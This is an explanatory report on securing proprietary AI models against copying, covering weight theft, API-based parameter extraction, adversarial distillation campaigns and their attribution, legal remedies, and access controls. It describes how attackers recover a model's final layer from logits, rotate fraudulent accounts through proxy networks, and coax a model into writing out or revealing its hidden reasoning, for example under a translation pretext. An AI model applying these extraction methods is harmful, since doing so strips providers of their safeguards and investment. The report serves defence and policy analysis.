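# Security by design for proprietary AI systems: access control, usage monitoring and protection against copying

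## What is protected and how it can be copied

A proprietary AI system is one that customers may use but not possess. The model runs on machines its owner controls. Customers send it text over the network and receive answers, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their strongest models this way. According to the policy journal Just Security, US developers spend billions on the computing that training requires, then try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. A rival who obtains a copy avoids much of that spending and competes for the same fees.

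### From tokens to an answer

The model has two parts: program code, and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds both can run it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-4's has about 100,000 of them. At each step the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the step like this:

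f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the text so far. The function g is nearly the whole model, and it turns p into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. W is the last layer, a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives the logits, one for each token. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total to give probabilities that add up to one. If "Paris" has a logit six points above "Lyon", it is about 400 times as likely. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

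Most customers see only the tokens the system picked. Some APIs have also returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. Many recent models also generate a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Companies usually hide the full trace from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) on copying from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

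### What the owner wants to keep

The weights are the obvious target, because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in a graphics processor's memory, notes that a competitor could deploy a stolen model at almost no further cost. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, who had been responsible for Anthropic's security for nine months, said he spent almost half his time "protecting that one file".

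Owners cannot simply lock a model's weights away, because the model earns money only while it runs, and the weights must be present wherever machines are serving customers. *CloakLM* describes those machines as a mix of rented processors, shared data centres and geographically dispersed sites. Owners therefore need to limit who can read the weights file and how much data can leave the network. Ideally, they would also run the model on hardware that keeps its memory encrypted, an approach known as confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

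Training methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them any technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Such knowledge is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. This knowledge has considerable value, since better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

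Stolen weights give a thief a working system the same day, while a stolen method lets a thief who has the necessary computers, data and engineers build better systems for years. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus mostly on dividing up knowledge inside the company, so that few people know all of it.

Reasoning traces differ from the other assets because the owner can choose not to send them. A trace records how the model got from a hard problem to its answer, which makes it good material for a rival to train another model on. If the owner withholds the trace, customers still get the answer but have a harder time checking it.

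The remaining asset is the model's behaviour, meaning what it does when given a task. The owner cannot withhold this and still have a product. Every answer sold is a sample of that behaviour, so the owner can only control who gets samples, how many, and in what form.

### Three routes to a copy

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal its weights, by breaking into the network, recruiting an employee or reading a server's memory. The thief gets an exact copy and can run it without the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice has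 reasons to keep quiet. RAND grades protection against weight theft on a scale from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states.

A second route is to send requests through the ordinary API and compute part of the model from the numbers in the responses, which requires no break-in. Carlini and colleagues showed how this can work on real products. The hidden state has only h numbers, where h is the model's width, while the list of logits has one for every token in the vocabulary, often many times more. All possible lists of logits therefore lie in a space of h dimensions. Someone who collects more than h lists will find that each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the point where this starts reveals h. On Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model used as a test, this method gave 2,048, the true width.

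An attacker can also recover the last layer, W, from the same data, apart from a transformation that is mathematically undetermined. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The layer is a small part of each model. Earlier researchers had reconstructed entire networks from queries, but only much smaller and simpler ones, and Carlini and colleagues explain that those techniques do not scale to production language models.

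The remaining way to copy a model is to reproduce its behaviour without taking its weights. In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. A distiller collects prompts and the teacher's answers to them, then adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, usually because a small student of a large flagship model is faster and cheaper to run and may fit on a phone, according to the Frontier Model Forum. When a company distils its own model, its engineers can train the student on the teacher's probabilities and hidden states as well as its text.

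Distillation is authorised when it happens within the company that owns the teacher model or under a licence that allows it, and adversarial when it happens without the owner's permission. The technique may be the same in both cases, so a ban on distillation as such would make little sense. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of copying American models on a large scale, calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique.

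An adversarial distiller usually has only the teacher model's outputs to work from. The quality of the student model depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and partly on the computing power available to train on them. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that the student may also pick up the teacher's skills with little of its safety training.

Apart from how they are made, copies differ in how closely they match the original. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, from fidelity, where it gives the same output as the original on every input. A business rival will mostly be content with accuracy. If the copy writes equally good software, it doesn't matter to the rival that the code comments are worded differently.

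Researchers often call both kinds of copying by query "model extraction". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies parameter recovery as a subtype of copying a model's functions. The difference between the two kinds matters to defenders because an API that returns only text withholds the numbers needed to calculate W but still supplies everything a student model needs. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, 2026) builds a benchmark around attacks on such text-only APIs.

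### One request, from account to log

Suppose a law firm's software sends a forty-page contract to a model and asks for every clause that lets either side terminate. In a simplified scheme, the request goes through five stages: account check, gateway, model, output filter and log. Real providers split or merge some of these stages.

The account check begins before the firm sends any requests. The firm gives a name, a means of payment and perhaps proof of identity, and receives an API key, a secret string that its software attaches to every request. Rules about who may become a customer, and in which countries, apply at this stage.

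The contract then arrives at the gateway, the server that receives requests before they reach the model. The gateway matches the key to the account, checks that the account may use this model, and counts the request against a limit. It can also refuse certain options, such as returning log-probabilities along with the text.

The machines that hold the weights are behind the gateway. They convert the contract into tokens, and the model then generates a reasoning trace followed by the list of clauses. The firm has no direct access to these machines. They are protected by rules on staff access, caps on outgoing data (egress limits) and encrypted memory, which work mainly against people who try to bypass the gateway instead of sending requests through it.

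Before the response reaches the customer, a filter removes or encrypts the reasoning trace and strips out numbers the customer does not need. If the account looks suspicious, the filter may also change the wording to make the response less useful as training material or easier to trace. The log records the account, time, request and response.

Requests that have passed the gateway still need to be logged, because a copyist's request can be word for word the same as the law firm's. Someone building a training set on legal reasoning also sends a contract and asks for the termination clauses, but repeats this with 50,000 other contracts, using 300 accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes extraction in general as many queries that look plausible one at a time, so the signal may be weak in each query and build up only over a window of traffic.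 None of the five stages does much to protect training methods, which are recorded in the company's code and documents and known to its staff.

### Security by design and retrofit

Security by design means making protection a requirement of the architecture before building the system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has pressed software makers to work this way and insists that AI is software like any other. It describes the result as software "designed securely from inception to end-of-life", as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. Joint guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's site extends these principles to AI systems and models. CISA's definition is about keeping attackers out of devices, data and connected infrastructure. To protect a model from copying, the seller also has to guard it against some of its customers.

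A retrofit adds protection to a system already in use. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. An API that had returned only text from the start would have needed no such change, and no customer could have written software that relied on the extra numbers returned with the text.

Designers had principles for protecting computer systems long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) pictured protection as a wall around each valuable object, with a guarded door. They also recognized that shared, remote systems are difficult to protect because the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user". Three of their principles apply directly to the request path.

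Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage from an error or a break-in and shortens the list of suspects afterwards. For example, the output filter has to read answers but has no reason to open the weights file, so an attacker who takes over the filter gets the answers that pass through it but not the model. An engineer who tests the model's legal reasoning can send it questions through the gateway and never needs a copy.

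Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A gateway gives little protection if engineers have left open a test connection straight to the model. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the gateway treats a key as valid for an hour after checking it, a copyist whose account the provider has just closed can keep collecting answers for the rest of that hour. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which no gateway can provide alone when requests come through a proxy network, a set of intermediaries that resell or relay access. The network presents a valid key but hides the person using it.

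Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it has been permitted, so anything nobody thought about stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder favour this approach because users soon report access that is wrongly refused, while access that is wrongly granted may go unnoticed for years. Suppose a new version of the model puts its reasoning trace in a response field with a different name. A filter that deletes a list of forbidden fields will send the trace to every customer. A filter that passes only the "answer" field will drop it, and at worst a customer who expected more will complain.

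## Copying a model by training on its answers

Someone who wants to copy only a model's behaviour can ask it questions, as a customer would, and keep the answers. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported such campaigns, and three US security agencies then issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. These reports give good evidence that somebody collected answers in enormous numbers, weaker evidence of who was behind each campaign, and still weaker evidence of how much the campaigns contributed to the resulting models.

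### From prompts to a trained student

The distiller starts by choosing a skill to copy, because the student model learns only the skills that the prompts elicit. A company building a general-purpose model tends to want skills that are scarce in public text, such as completing long programming tasks in which the model runs tools and corrects its own mistakes.

A distiller can use a program to generate thousands of prompts as variations on one template. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example that asks Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". The distiller can also have the teacher invent tasks, or reuse requests from real people. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a later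 disclosure, describes labs that fed Claude their own users' conversations, silently rerouted customers' requests to it and bought transcripts from resellers. Reused requests are hard to tell from ordinary traffic because real users wrote them.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a lab there usually gets access through proxy networks. The lab's software sends prompts and stores each one with Claude's answer. When a provider blocks one route, the software may switch to another automatically, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

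The collected answers include refusals, duplicates and mistakes, which the distiller has to remove. Some answers are easy to check, such as programs that can be run against tests. For the rest, the distiller can ask a strong model to pick out the bad ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes distillers using the American model they are copying for this as well, even to find subtle reasoning errors.

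Training on the cleaned answers is called supervised fine-tuning. The student reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Each token carries a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.0. The training program adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty across all the answers. Without the teacher's probabilities, an outsider sees only the one token chosen at each step and needs more examples to learn the same thing.

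The teacher can also grade the student's answers in reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and training favours the better ones. Suppose the student drafts four answers to a question, and the teacher, following a written rubric, gives them 9, 6, 5 and 4 points. In a common version of the method, training makes the first answer more likely in proportion to its three-point lead over the average of 6, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less likely. CNAS points out that some grading takes a very capable model, such as judging whether a large program still has all its features after translation into another programming language, while checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability.

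Besides giving the distiller good judgements, grading lets the student improve on its own attempts without having to copy the teacher's wording. A grade can also be just a few tokens long. The number of exchanges in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to how much the student gained from it.

Each kind of training also makes the other more effective. A student that has imitated good solutions can solve more of the hard problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from. This effect, which CNAS calls a flywheel, explains why a distiller might return to the teacher at several stages of training.

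### What the companies and agencies have reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than one per cent.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills the prompts targeted | Anthropic's stated link to the company |
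|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding; use and coordination of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

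Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In the DeepSeek campaign, some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. These prompts produce a plausible reasoning trace even when the provider hides the real one.

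Google's Threat Intelligence Group disclosed a smaller case the same month, a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. CNAS notes that Google did not identify the culprits. OpenAI told members of the House China committee, in a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models and those of other US labs.

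In September, Anthropic reported higher numbers, with nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July 2026, to the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

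In their advisory, published the same week, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that each had allegedly used. They say, for instance, that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. They also say the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. In its technical report, DeepSeek had limited that figure to the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments.

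### How well the attributions hold up

Anthropic says it identified each of the three companies "with high confidence" from matching network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The February announcement describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check the matches. Anthropic also has interests at stake, because it competes with the accused companies and uses the same announcement to argue for the export controls on AI chips that it has long supported.

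The case against DeepSeek is the best supported, because it draws on more than one company's records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement to Congress that DeepSeek employees wrote code to harvest model outputs and got around OpenAI's restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source. Microsoft's researchers had already noticed people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a senior White House official made the same accusation about Moonshot and Kimi K3 in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, which fits the accusation.

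Even correctly matching an account to a company does not show what the company did with the answers. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. An engineer in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's regional rules, but this is distillation only if the answer is used to train a model. Prompts that repeat one template tens of thousands of times are much harder to explain as ordinary work.

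Some of the dates implied by the advisory's lists of models are impossible. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that same month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek had published the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and probably the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available out of the twelve.

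A fairly innocent explanation is that the agencies gave the wrong end date and ran several versions together. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the V3 name until late 2025, and the later American models could have contributed to those. The Moonshot list oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so training on its answers requires no false account. These errors don't clear either company, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists closely, and the advisory's company-by-company account includes no records that could be used to correct them. I would put more weight on the companies' own disclosures than on the lists.

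The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this wording is hedged, and that saying the government knew of the campaigns is a weaker charge than saying it directed them.

China rejects all of the US accusations. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but added that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

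The ministry is right that the practice is common. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to each other (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The ministry's point responds to the charge of distilling, but the American companies complain mainly about thousands of false accounts, which neither ministry's statement addresses in any detail.

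### How much capability a student gains

The agencies make the largest claim, which is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models.

An April memorandum from the White House had a different emphasis. In it, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said foreign companies cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead produce similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes his warning that companies building on "such fragile foundations"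 should have little confidence in their models. Both accounts could be true, since a company might depend heavily on distillation and still end up with a weaker model than the one it copied. But they have different implications for policy, because a copy that always falls short is less of a threat to the owner's business.

Early experiments gave reason to doubt that this method copies a model's abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. On targeted tests, however, the training closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT unless the imitation data covered the task heavily. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its knowledge. Gudibande and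 colleagues concluded that a developer would do better to build a stronger base model.

When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported an experiment with two copies of a base model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one copy on about 800,000 examples, which included R1's answers and reasoning traces, and the other with large-scale reinforcement learning. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first copy solved 72.6%, the second 47.0%, and R1 itself 79.8%. For a model of this size, distillation worked much better than independent training and brought performance close to R1's, at least in a subject where answers are easy to check.

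DeepSeek did this distillation under the best conditions, because it owned the teacher model and could use its full reasoning. Anthropic has since measured how much worse a student model does without that access. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic's students scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, after training on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% after training on summaries. Working out how much of either student's skill came from Claude would also require the student's score before training.

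Nobody outside the accused Chinese companies can run the experiment that would show how much distillation helped their models. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train a company's model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need the company's base model and its private training data. Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because different causes can produce the same results. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a decision to devote scarce computing power to commercially valuable skills.

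CNAS nevertheless thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on. Its main argument is that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not keep paying for distillation if it didn't work. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has urged Chinese AI companies to break free of "their reliance on shortcuts". Distillation therefore likely helps, but how much is unknown.

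Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS finds that even a third of this total would be far larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. But the three companies did not take equal shares. The comparison holds for MiniMax and Moonshot, but at Lambert's rate DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set.

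Sokhansanj infers from the same imbalance that heavy distillation may matter less than people assume, since DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude yet makes some of China's strongest models. The doubt is reasonable, but the exchange counts are weak evidence for it. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, OpenAI says DeepSeek was harvesting from it as well, and part of DeepSeek's traffic used Claude as a grader, where a small number of tokens may have a large effect.

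Factors other than distillation may also explain China's progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list domestic talent, data and computing power, along with smuggled chips, espionage and training environments bought from American suppliers. They consider the influence of distillation "plausibly significant", which is about as strong a claim as the public evidence supports. The experiments show that a capable student can gain a lot in a particular skill from a better teacher, but not that the six companies would have little without distillation.

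In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. This may provide a rough test of whether distillation is the core of these companies' work. If it is, their next models should perform worse, unless they can get what they need from another American provider.

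### Why the law gives limited help

Copyright is poorly suited to preventing distillation. US law requires a human author, a rule the courts confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and a model's answer usually has none. Copyright also protects expression rather than ideas or methods, and a distiller mainly wants the model's behaviour, not its wording. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, compares the distiller to a student who attends a professor's public lectures and builds a shorter course from the notes. Patents are no better because, as Sokhansanj points out, distillation does not by itself copy a patented method.

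Trade secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A provider can hardly claim that its ordinary answers are secret, because it sells them to anyone with an account. Its best argument is that someone who collects answers in bulk through false accounts learns more than any normal customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a roughly similar claim proceed against a company that had scraped insurance quotes in bulk from a rival's website. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not apply to distillation, because it concerned a private database and copied code.

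Sokhansanj concedes that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning traces, but as of July 2026 saw no evidence that they had. That may already be out of date. According to Сизов, Anthropic's September report describes campaigns that tricked Claude into revealing its reasoning directly, in one case by presenting the request as a translation into Japanese. A provider that hides its traces and can prove someone extracted them has a more plausible trade secret claim than one that sends them to every customer.

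Distillers clearly break the terms of use, but a claim for breach of contract does little against someone who signed up under a false name, and the party that accepted the terms may be a reseller that has since vanished. A breach is also not normally a crime. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they were allowed to see.

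Sokhansanj sees the most promising legal route in how the distiller gained access. A company that returns under a false identity after a provider has cut it off looks more like a trespasser than a customer who broke the terms of service. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. So a provider's account checks may have some legal value even when they fail to keep a distiller out, because they mark the boundary that the distiller crossed. However, according to Just Security, indictments of people in China would likely be hard to enforce under any statute.

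Congress is considering sanctions in response to these gaps. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the Secretary of State assess which foreign entities are extracting capabilities from closed American models, and would create a public list of them. Those responsible could then face blocking sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the official cost estimate, puts the required spending at $35 million through 2031.

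Critics object that the bill's definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at will. They want to limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that they also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The impossible dates in the advisory make the demand for evidence somewhat more persuasive.

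The bill appears to have stalled since the committee vote. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. It will lapse unless Congress acts before the session ends in early January 2027. A separate, more modest bipartisan proposal from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

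## Controlling who can query the model

The law does little once a copyist has the answers, so a provider has to do most of its screening when customers sign up and when their requests reach the gateway. The law firm with the forty-page contract has to pass checks on its identity, payment, country and owners before it gets an API key. The key comes with certain permissions and a usage limit, and the provider can later revoke it. Through this process, the provider learns a fair amount about who opened the account but very little about where the answers go.

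### From sign-up to revocation

A phone number is weak proof of identity because some businesses supply numbers just to get people through sign-up checks, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A government document is stronger proof, and in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for one through an outside company, Persona. Users have to show the physical document, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital driving licence, and may also have to take a live selfie. If the check works, the provider knows that a real person with a matching document was present on one occasion, but not who will send later prompts or whether somebody paid that person to complete the check.

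Companies give a legal name, an address and a registration number. These details show that the company exists, but a distiller can register a company too.

A payment card, unless stolen, ties the account to a cardholder whom a bank has checked. When a customer buys access through a reseller, often with WeChat or Alipay, the provider sees only the reseller's payment. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 also took cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American companies released new models, though it could not confirm why.

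In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. The gateway can compare a customer's network address with its billing country, but the address shows only the location of the last machine that relayed the request. Ownership is even harder to check, because a registration number does not show who owns a company through a chain of holding companies.

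Chinese users are excluded mostly by the AI companies' own terms. Chainalysis describes the exclusion as a US government ban, which seems wrong or at least too simple. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not currently treat answers served through an API as items under its export rules.

An API key proves only that the sender has the key, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that had resold stolen keys to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers used the service to make non-consensual deepfake images. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests how hard it is to remedy a leaked key through the courts.

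Providers can make stolen keys less useful by shortening their lifespan. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the rulebook for its vetted security customers, requires them to replace keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from these customers. It recommends workload identity federation instead, which leaves no long-lived secret for an employee to expose by accident. The customer's program proves its identity to a service the customer already uses, such as its cloud provider, and exchanges that proof for a short-lived credential.

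Permissions determine what a user with a valid credential can access. When Anthropic approves an organisation for a special programme, the approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns the programme to a workspace, a section of the account with its own members, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A bank can therefore apply the principle of least privilege by giving sensitive capabilities to its security team but not its marketing department. These permissions do not stop a member of the security team from passing the model's answers to someone else.

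A quota limits each account, so the most a distiller can take is the quota multiplied by the number of accounts. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could exceed. A quota low enough to stop them would have been too low for ordinary customers. The traffic Anthropic reported in September was more concentrated, with around 850 exchanges per account on the busiest day. Under a cap of 200 a day, the operators would have needed about 15,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to reach that day's volume.

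Customers can also pay to exceed many quotas. Subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos models, and can then buy credits for more. A limit like this rations computing power among honest customers, but it doesn't stop a distiller with enough money to buy more usage.

When a provider revokes an account's access, the operator replaces the account. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large Chinese relay service, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Closing accounts still helps because replacing each one takes money and time, but the provider has to close them faster than the operator can profitably open new ones.

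### One model, two levels of access

Some capabilities are risky enough that a provider may want to know much more about the customer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone, has safeguards that divert requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers chosen in collaboration with the US government.

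The current versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so customers get Mythos by passing a review, not by paying more per token. Organisations can apply through a life sciences programme or a cybersecurity programme. The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers since October, and each tier covers Mythos as well as the Opus and Sonnet models.

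| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses; writing tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
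| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in reviews |

Applicants for the Red Team tier must provide much more than an identity document. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm that has neither must provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic wants links to registries it can check and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Faking a record that other organisations have built up over years takes much longer than buying a passport scan, which a fraudster can do in an afternoon.

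The programme also makes accounts harder to share. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only people from the team named in its application. In Anthropic's Console, the control panel for API customers, every administrator counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it.

Approved firms may not give their own clients direct access to the model. They can apply to run a service in which their staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work, or, in the Defense tier, to build a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can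 try to steer the model, while one who receives only a patch or an alert has far less to work with. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5 this way. The restriction should also make copying harder, since someone trying to distill the model can't choose the prompts and sees only one narrow kind of answer.

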